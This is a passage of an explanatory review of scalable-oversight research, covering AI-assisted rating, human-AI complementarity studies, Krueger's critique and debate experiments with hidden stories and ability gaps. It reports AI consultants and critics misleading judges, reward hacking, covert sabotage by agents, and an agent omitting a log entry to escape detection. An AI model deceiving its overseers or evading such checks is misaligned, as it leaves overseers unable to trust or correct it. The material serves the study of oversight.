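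Two studies in 2026 tried similar ideas on a wider range of tasks, with less success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with over 420 people who had no specialist knowledge. The people got 49.9% of the questions right and the model got 68.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, but the study was much too small to detect a 0.4-point improvement reliably. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7% on these, which is behind the assisted people by less than one question.

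Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, picked tasks where both people and models make mistakes, including judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe and whether a model is lying. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% of 3,957 questions right, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got 65.3%. The committees and the model often failed on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

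The researchers tried to choose automatically between people's judgments and the models', mostly by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate source. People evidently know things that the models don't, but it is hard to tell when to rely on people's judgment.

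### Errors that raters would have endorsed

OpenAI's strongest evidence on this point comes from an audit of its own training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked as flawless, most of them unrelated to code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other raters reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

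RLHF would have rewarded those answers, so catching them is close to what scalable oversight is for. But the audit had no answer key, so a persuasive false alarm would have counted as a success. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about problems that don't exist, so this could easily happen. The 24% also covers only the answers that CriticGPT had picked out, which may explain part of the difference.

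GopherCite's quotations show how helping raters can make a wrong answer easier to accept. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative when raters compared them with reference answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan.

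The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were false, so better instructions might have fixed part of this. But the format also favours these mistakes. Few web pages explain that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model giving the true answer may have nothing to quote. A quotation can also be accurate but misleading, such as when it describes one study and leaves out several that failed to replicate it. Training rewarded GopherCite for quotations that raters found convincing, so it had some incentive to choose misleading ones. Menick and colleagues suggested adding an opponent that looks for contrary quotations, as in debate.

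Showing raters an assistant's verdict can do more harm than showing them quotations. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. When raters saw only its search results and quotations, they improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences it had judged correctly, and they did no worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they reached 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but they trusted it too much and did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged.

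The same thing seems to have happened in the later studies. Raters in Xu and colleagues' experiment gained 17.4 percentage points on questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly, but showed no significant improvement on those it got wrong. Shi and colleagues found a decline on questions that Sonnet got wrong. Unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were right only 20.6% of the time, although the researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden Sonnet's confidence.

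On a task close to real oversight, unaided committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, compared with 81.2% for committees who saw Sonnet's candidate answers and 84.9% for committees helped by Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused these differences. If it did, it made raters endorse errors they would otherwise have caught.

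Splitting a question into parts can also lose its point. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide questions into parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people, but this produced no gain on any of three sets of questions about deception. When a conversation touched on gardening, for example, the model wrote smaller questions about the gardening advice, so raters never got to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On one test of whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging a task, unaided people had been fairly good at spotting warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at detecting sabotage hidden in routine operations.

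### Does the help improve as models do?

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Larger critics also missed fewer planted bugs in the CriticGPT experiments. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match what CriticGPT gained from learning to criticise.

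That is encouraging, but it mostly concerns the quality of the critiques, and a rater also has to know which critiques to believe. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. Less encouragingly, they found no clear sign that explanation was catching up as models grew. A large model may therefore recognise a flaw and still fail to describe it to the rater.

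The most direct test would give comparable raters help from weaker and stronger versions of the same assistant, but none of the three complementarity studies did this. Jain and colleagues did observe raters improving with practice. Individual raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. This suggests that help suited to novices can hold back more skilled raters.

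It is also becoming harder to find questions on which a layperson's judgement could add anything. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of factual questions from their attempts to combine judgements because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty sets of questions and rejected all but eight, often because the models' scores were close to perfect.

### Krueger's objection

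David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. He thought such research looked mostly like capabilities research, work that makes AI more powerful. People often justify it by the prospect of an AI chief executive whose decisions nobody could reliably evaluate unaided, but Krueger would rather not build one. He wanted developers to focus on making AI do simpler things safely, where people feel able to judge the results themselves or with conventional tools, and he wanted broad agreement against anything more ambitious.

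One commenter replied that the danger comes from a system smart enough to be a chief executive, whether or not anyone gives it the job. The commenter argued that training smarter models and only fine-tuning them on tasks with measurable results would encourage reward hacking, and that it would make more sense to stop building such large models. Krueger thought the two requests were compatible. Another commenter thought safety researchers should mostly leave this work to companies, which will have every reason to develop superhuman training methods themselves. Krueger didn't go that far. He allowed that the work might be justified if others would do it anyway, but urged extreme caution with that argument.

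CriticGPT fits Krueger's description fairly well, since a model that finds bugs is useful to anyone who writes software. But his alternative has the same problem. He expected that training AI to do simple things safely would require methods for learning more from each human judgement, and a third commenter pointed out that such methods also advance capabilities.

Krueger later added that his main concern was a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers would argue that a system is safe because raters approved of it with an assistant's help, but that argument requires a safe assistant, and he didn't think anyone had worked out how to build one. The results from Shi and colleagues show that this worry isn't only theoretical. Raters who used their assistants made more of the same mistakes as the models, even though, as far as anyone knows, the assistants weren't trying to deceive them.

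He did see a use for assisted rating as an extra safeguard. Developers could release a system only if raters judged it safe both with and without assistance. Unaided raters did better on the unsafe plans, and this rule would have kept that advantage. It would also cause more false alarms, because assisted raters did better on the safe plans.

### Do companies use it?

If assisted rating were ordinary product work, companies would probably be using it. Yet Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They make this claim in passing and cite no source. Their paper proposes that AI developers explain their work, without help from AI, to independent auditors.

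The CriticGPT announcement is the closest thing to a counterexample. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labelling pipeline to assist trainers, and that it planned to put the work into practice. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to use the method commercially, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI ever used critic-assisted ratings to train a released model. The audit of "flawless" answers used real ChatGPT training data, but it was an experiment.

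The answer also depends a lot on what counts as scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. According to their summary, Anthropic relies partly on automatic reviews to check the work of its AI agents, and people step in only for exceptions. If one AI system checking another counts as scalable oversight, it is already in production. But automatic review mostly replaces the human reviewer, while assisted rating is meant to make the reviewer better.

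So the claim seems right if it means that no company has documented people using AI help in production to judge work they couldn't judge alone. Companies don't have to publish how their raters work, so they may be doing this without documenting it.

This weakens the accusation that companies would have done all this research for profit. If a method had obvious commercial value, it should be easier to find in products more than four years after GopherCite. This argument is stronger for debate than for CriticGPT, which OpenAI did intend to use.

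Outsiders can't learn from practice that nobody has described, which also weakens OpenAI's defence that building assistants teaches people how AI-assisted evaluation works. The CriticGPT experiments left out the most important step, comparing a model trained on critic-assisted ratings with one trained on ordinary ratings, because it would have cost too much. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but acknowledged that critics might instead introduce consistent errors of their own.

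## What do experiments show when the judge lacks information?

The assisted-rating studies mostly used raters and models as they were, so the difference in what each knew was partly due to chance. In the judge experiments, researchers create that difference deliberately, and what they can learn depends on how they create it.

The best-known positive results for debate come from experiments with an information gap, where the system knows more than the judge only because someone withheld something from the judge. This differs from an ability gap, where the system does the task better than the judge even though both see the same material.

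### Five ways to put a judge at a disadvantage

Many experimenters hide a text, usually a short story, from the judge. Old science fiction works well because nobody can guess the plot from general knowledge. The judge depends on the debaters for facts she can't look up, as she would when supervising a superhuman system. But she would understand the story if she could read it.

Other experiments show the judge the text but limit reading time. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. This is realistic in one respect, because overseers of fast AI systems will certainly be short of time. Amodei and colleagues described the same problem in 2016, and more time solves it. A quick reader can solve it too. One participant, who the researchers suspected had a talent for speed-reading, answered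 89% of the questions correctly without help, while the other four averaged 49%.

Laypeople lack knowledge that would take more than a sentence to explain. Carro and colleagues recruited people with no special expertise in subjects such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, and asked them to choose between two statements before reading any debate. They were right 48.5% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing, so they didn't know the answers. But experts did, and the participants could have found the answers with a search engine if the researchers hadn't told them not to. A superhuman system, by contrast, may know things that no expert can confirm.

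Experimenters can also withhold tools or reasoning from the judge. The debater might have a tool that the judge lacks, or be able to work through the problem in private before it argues. A superhuman system will probably also have better tools than its overseer and think for much longer. In an experiment, though, the judge could catch up by using the same tool, and might easily follow the hidden reasoning if she saw it.

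Finally, the experimenter can use a smaller model as the judge, which is the most direct way to create an ability gap. Carro and colleagues prefer to choose stronger and weaker models by their general test scores, because these reflect many abilities at once. But a weak model is an odd substitute for a person, because it has learned from much the same text as the debaters and may share their mistakes.

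Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object to relying on hidden texts. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in many abilities, including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Hiding a text from the judge reproduces only a lack of facts, so it can't fully test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. In the debate about prime numbers described earlier, for example, the judge understood the question and knew what a prime was, but couldn't do a billion checks.

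Carro and colleagues accept this criticism but argue in an appendix that every way of creating a gap, including theirs, is an imperfect proxy. They recommend combining several proxies and directly measuring what the judge knows beforehand. These steps catch experiments in which the judge had no real disadvantage, but they don't show how a proxy's results would change with a superhuman system.

### Two early experiments with time limits

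Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran some of the first experiments of this kind in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. They used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages, and limited the judges' time with the text. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debates didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, whether debaters had one turn each or two.

Samuel Bowman, who had worked on both of those papers, was also the lead author of the sandwiching trial in which people consulted a chat model, without any debate, and improved a lot. Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to timed QuALITY questions and five others to exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level, all with four possible answers. Participants answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, then a different 100 without it.

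On the exam questions, people averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model. On the timed reading, they went from 49% to 77%. The model's best scores by itself were 66% and 67%, so people using the model did better than either did alone. When the researchers combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, assisted accuracy rose to 78% and 86%. These scores were still below expert accuracy on the exam, which the researchers estimated at 90%, and the 93.5% for readers without a time limit.

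These averages cover only four people per task. The researchers excluded the speed-reader and one person who scored 84% on the exam questions unaided, because both did better alone than the model. Including them would have broken the rule that the model must know something the judge doesn't. The researchers acknowledged that excluding them also made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless.

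Participants used the model differently on the two tasks. During the timed reading, the story was on the screen, so they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched for it in the story. If the model paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive term from its answer, such as "radium gun". On the exam questions, they had nowhere to look up the answers. They learned to trust the model on historical facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also restarted the conversation and asked about each answer separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

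The people with a text to check also estimated their own accuracy better. With the model's help, average confidence on the timed reading rose from 38% to 75%, close to the actual accuracy of 77%. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above the actual accuracy of 75%, and some participants accepted false claims because they sounded plausible. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but we would expect this result if the model helped most by finding things that people could then verify.

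It is less clear why conversation with an unreliable model helped when short debates between people hadn't. One difference is that Bowman's participants could keep asking questions. Another is that nobody had assigned the model to defend a wrong answer.

### Human debaters and then AI debaters

Debate first succeeded on these questions a year later, in an experiment by a New York University group that also included Bowman. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge completely. They recruited 19 people to argue and judge, 12 of them from the university's debating team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and defended different answers. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The website highlighted real quotations so the judge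 could tell they came from the story.

The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. At the end, she stated how probable she thought each answer was, and received a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she had requested another round. If she said 50% at the start and stopped, she would score −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities, penalizes confident mistakes severely and subtracts a little for each extra round. Without that deduction, the debaters could keep quoting until the judge had seen the whole story, which would take about 55 rounds.

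Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where nobody argued the other side. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by immediately reporting 50% confidence. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

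The researchers also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as debater and consultant, and found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 kept reusing the same quotations. It was also bad at lying. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models helped judges answer more accurately. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, write 16 candidates for each argument. A model that hadn't seen the story then picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debate lasted three rounds, and software marked which quotations appeared in the story. In the main test with human judges, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

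| Experiment | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people argue, people judge | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 argues, people judge | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, people judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, a model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who judged the debates did nearly as well as people in an earlier study who had read the stories and scored 89% on a wider set of questions. Readers would probably score higher on the questions used here, because the researchers kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. Model judges closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing without the story and answering with it.

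Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, because a method for supervising superhuman systems has to keep working as the systems get better at persuasion. However, the more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, so some of the improvement may have come from the judge seeing more of the story.

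These results help explain why Parrish's debates failed. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael's group attributed the difference between their result and Parrish's to longer debates, judges being free to ask questions, and judges being unable to read the story at all. But Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and the model judges did best after only one or two rounds. The missing story therefore seems to be the most important of these differences, which would mean that debate helped the judges who had the most to learn from quotations, although Khan's debaters were models and Parrish's were people.

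### A quotation and a line of proof

Suppose the story is about a captain who receives a distress call and refuses to land. The judge has to decide whether he was short of fuel or knew the call was fake. She hasn't read the story, so at first she can only guess. One debater tells her the tanks were almost empty. The other quotes a sentence, "He had recorded that message himself, eleven years ago," which the software confirms is in the story.

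The judge now has the fact she was missing. She needs no special skill to see what it implies, and would have reached the same answer by the same reasoning if she had read the story herself. The real experiments were harder because Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers could settle from one or two sentences. Their judges had to piece several quotations together and consider what each debater had left out, but people do this sort of thinking whenever they read fiction.

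Now suppose the judge has to decide whether a proof is valid. There is a well-known false proof that all horses are the same colour. A single horse has the same colour as itself. Assume that any group of n horses shares one colour. Then in any group of n + 1, the first n horses share a colour, and so do the last n. These two groups overlap, so all n + 1 horses have the same colour. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of horses.

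Anyone who has seen a few horses knows that they aren't all the same color, but suppose the proof were about an unfamiliar mathematical object instead. The judge has the whole proof and can't find the mistake. A debater quotes the line "These two groups overlap", and the software confirms that the line is in the proof. This doesn't help the judge, because she had already read the line, and it is the false one. If there are only two horses, each group contains one horse, so the groups don't overlap.

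Checking a quotation works for stories because events normally happened if the text says they did. But quoting a line from a proof gives no evidence that it follows from the line before. Fifty-five rounds of quotation would give the first judge everything she needed, and the second judge had everything from the start.

A good opponent could still help the second judge by telling her to try the argument with two horses, and she might then see the problem for herself. Debate is meant to close an ability gap this way, by having the opponent find a small part of the problem that the judge can check. But the judge also has to understand why a failure with two horses ruins the proof for a thousand, and many mistakes have no counterexample that simple.

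### Retrieving evidence or checking reasoning?

The judges in Khan's experiments seem to have depended mainly on being given facts. Khan and colleagues tested a model judge on debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It did worst with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments made it much less accurate.

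The human judges' mistakes suggest something similar. The researchers read the transcript of every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. The judge made an invalid leap of logic in only 2%. Of the 16 judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

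*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also hides the story from the judge, but takes a different view of this set-up. It argues that a judge who sees only the debate has to decide by the quality of the arguments, which makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. This may be true of the debaters' skill, since they have to work out which passages matter and how to answer an opponent, but it is harder to believe of the judge's, given that Khan's model judge did better with no arguments to assess.

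Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage. They infer that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification. In their own experiments, the judge sees a programming or logic problem and the proposed answer, so there is nothing left to retrieve. A critic helped the judge with some pairs of models but not others. When it helped, it gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

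Other recent results fit this distinction. When Kenton and colleagues hid an article from model judges, debate helped the judges, though less than giving them the article did. When they hid nothing, the results were mixed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. They offer this as a plausible explanation for why their model judges mostly gained nothing from debate, but they didn't test it directly.

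### Long logs and unread code

Real overseers will also lack information. An AI agent working overnight may produce a log that nobody has time to read, or more code than any team can review. Even an overseer who could understand every line would need to know which lines to check. Hiding a story from the judge imitates this problem, which is already common, so debate's success on stories should be encouraging.

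In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge saw on average only 3.5% of the story, fewer than a thousand characters. The researchers considered this promising for questions about bodies of knowledge too large for any judge to learn.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an agent sent customer records to an outside server. If it did, and the log is complete, one entry could prove it, and the overseer would understand that entry at once. If two systems have read the log and one of them gains by finding the entry, they should reveal it more reliably than a single system that chooses which excerpts to show. The experiments with stories support this quite directly. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when the consultant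 gave none, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

An informed opponent should therefore also help when the evidence is a log, but only if the log is trustworthy. Khan and colleagues stress that their results depend on verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent an account in which its answer was correct. Their debaters could not alter the story. An agent that writes or can edit its own log could leave out the entry that matters, and software that checks quotations against the log would not detect the omission.

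The debaters also have to find the evidence, which gets harder as the text gets longer. They often missed the best quotation even in a story of a few thousand words. This problem matters most when the correct answer is that something never happened. No quotation can prove that the agent didn't send the records, so the overseer has to rely on the opponent's failure to find an entry showing that it did. That failure is fairly good evidence in a short story, but in a log of ten million lines it may only mean that the opponent didn't look in the right place. Khan and colleagues left open how well their approach would work with much more evidence, and pointed out that stronger models may rely on knowledge from their training that no tool can cite or verify.

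An overseer who hasn't read a program's code may lack only information, or she may also be unable to work out the answer from the code. If she wants to know whether the program ever deletes its backups, one line may answer the question, and she only needs to see it. But she could read every relevant line and still not know whether two parts of the program could corrupt each other's data when they run at the same time. More quotations from the code wouldn't help her, and the experiments with hidden stories give little reason to think that a debate would.

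## What do experiments show when the system is abler than its judge?

When judges see everything the debaters see but are worse at the task, debate has helped them less than it did when only the debaters could read the story. It has still helped in some experiments with this kind of ability gap.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of 128 questions, each reduced to a choice between two answers. For three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. For the other six, which included school mathematics, logic problems and college-level questions with images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. The science questions in GPQA appeared in both groups, once with an article explaining the answer hidden from the judge and once with nothing hidden.

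Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in the main experiments, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. No people took part, which kept costs low enough for about five million model calls.

When judges could see everything the debaters saw, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time probably made consultancy easy to beat.

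Judges who couldn't see the story could only guess without help, so they had a lot to gain from debate. A judge who can see a mathematics problem will often solve it alone, so debate can help only with the problems she would get wrong, where she is probably least able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Debate can also lead her to abandon correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic for two reasons. The theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only if the debaters have been trained to play the game well, and these debaters had been instructed but not trained. Also, developers mostly train and test chat models on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. The team suggested training models to judge debates and running comparisons with human judges.

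In another experiment, the model chose which answer to defend, as a real system would. When it argued alone, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the system's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge did slightly worse if the model had chosen correctly and much better if it hadn't. An opponent can therefore help a judge catch errors even when it improves the judge's average accuracy only a little.

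### A proposer and a critic

In their May 2026 experiment, Elasky and colleagues let the models choose which positions to argue. A model called the proposer writes an answer to a problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees. They argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer for two rounds with no critic. Because the experimenter doesn't assign answers to defend, consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in most earlier experiments.

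The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, but the judge can't run it. A puzzle answer counts as correct if every cell matches.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because ordinary accuracy can flatter a lazy judge. If 70 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate and has caught no mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict the judge can give:

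F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "correct", TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. For "incorrect", TP is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, FP the number of right answers rejected, and FN the number of wrong answers accepted. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

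The table shows how many points (hundredths) higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. Each percentage is the share of problems a model solves by itself.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
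| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped three of the judges and had no detectable effect on the other two, although the experiment could have missed a benefit smaller than about three to five points. There were only 120 puzzles, so the size of the gains on them is uncertain, plausibly from about 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pair and from 6 to 26 for the Claude pair. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, and they regard this figure as more robust.

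The critic helped mostly by getting judges to accept fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted a wrong answer in 16% to 28% of all cases after consultancy and in 8% to 19% after debate. It rejected correct answers about as often after either one. Reducing wrong acceptances is the more useful improvement for training, because training would otherwise reward those wrong answers.

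### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of just summarising it.

They tested the first requirement by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the answer. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair scored only 0.7 points better, so neither judge could gain much from its critic. Comparing how many problems each model could solve would not have revealed this, because the debater solved more than its judge in every pair. Every debater was also better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, including in the pairs where debate had no effect.

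A debate over one programming task shows the second requirement more clearly. The program had to construct a tree of n points for which a certain total equals s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program ruled out totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the examples given with the problem and one other trivial case, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up its own case with three points and a total of 3, worked out that three points give a total of at least 5, and rejected the program.

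The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity to catch an error but missed it. A program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on 0 but misreported its output. The judge replied with a table in which the program treated 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program has no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

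Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and label whether the judge had checked anything itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in the conditions without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% in those with one, seemingly because it deferred to the critic. The smaller Qwen pair's judge also checked less when a critic was present. Judges in the three pairs that benefited did their own checking in at least 78% of correct verdicts in every condition. No person verified Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but ordinary labelling errors probably don't explain so large a fall in the gpt-oss judge's checking.

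The researchers tested only five pairs, so they describe their condition as a hypothesis. Three pairs met both requirements and two met neither, so the experiment doesn't show whether one requirement would have been enough. It also can't fully separate the requirements from general capability, because the most capable pairs were the ones that benefited. The type of task may also have mattered, since both puzzle pairs benefited but two of the three programming pairs did not.

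### One critique was enough

In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the two Qwen pairs, adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer didn't reliably help the judge, so the critic's value doesn't seem to come simply from giving the judge more text to read.

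This supports criticism more than debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it. In their prime-counting example, the judge has nothing decisive to check until many rounds have passed. But a critic can prove a program wrong with a single input that makes it fail, which leaves little to argue about. Longer debates might still help with questions that can't be settled so quickly. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether the extra rounds would help train debaters.

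The researchers then replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy, but only from 0.83 to about 0.84 after debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge needed less help. One can read this as good news for weak overseers, since the smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge without one.

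However, in all three pairs that benefited, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's own. A developer who only wanted accurate verdicts could have used the critic's alone. An independent judge would be valuable if the critic might lie, but the experiment provides little evidence about that case. The prompt for the programming tasks described a collaborative review in which the critic won by assessing the answer correctly, so it had no incentive to mislead.

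On the programming tasks, 3% to 11% of the critics' assessments were objections to correct programs, typically based on a faulty account of what the program does. In one case, the critic skipped a line that updates a counter and concluded that the program gave the wrong result. It repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed out the missing line. A judge who can't run the program could easily believe such an account, and a critic that wanted to deceive the judge could presumably produce more convincing ones.

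### People who don't know the subject

Carro and colleagues included human judges, as Kenton's team had suggested. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, with one true statement in each pair. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned such flights and so restricted an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable.

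Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, the participant then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Roughly half the participants had started with a mistaken belief about the subject in general, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

The study published in October 2026 includes 507 human judgements across five experiments, but only 92 come from the main debate condition and 80 from consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a difference easily explained by chance.

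The participants who changed their minds provide the best evidence that debate helped. After a debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one, and only 4 switched the other way. Consultancy changed more minds, but slightly more people switched to the false statement (18) than to the true one (16). It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, although accuracy didn't improve. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

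Reading debates seems to have improved people's judgments without making them reliable. They chose between two options, and their final score of 57.6% in a sample of 92 is not significantly better than guessing. It is also not significantly different from the consultancy group's final score. The debate group had started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve.

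Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. After the debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, mainly because this final score is so close to the main group's 57.6%. But the score was not significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Carry-over would be very useful, because an overseer can't read a debate about every question, but a larger study is needed to establish it.

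These participants mostly lacked facts, like a judge who hasn't read the story. A debater could tell them that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and they would understand why that mattered. But their task was harder in one way, because software had confirmed the quotations from the stories, while nothing confirmed what Claude told these participants. They had to decide which of two confident accounts to believe.

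### The same debates with models as judges

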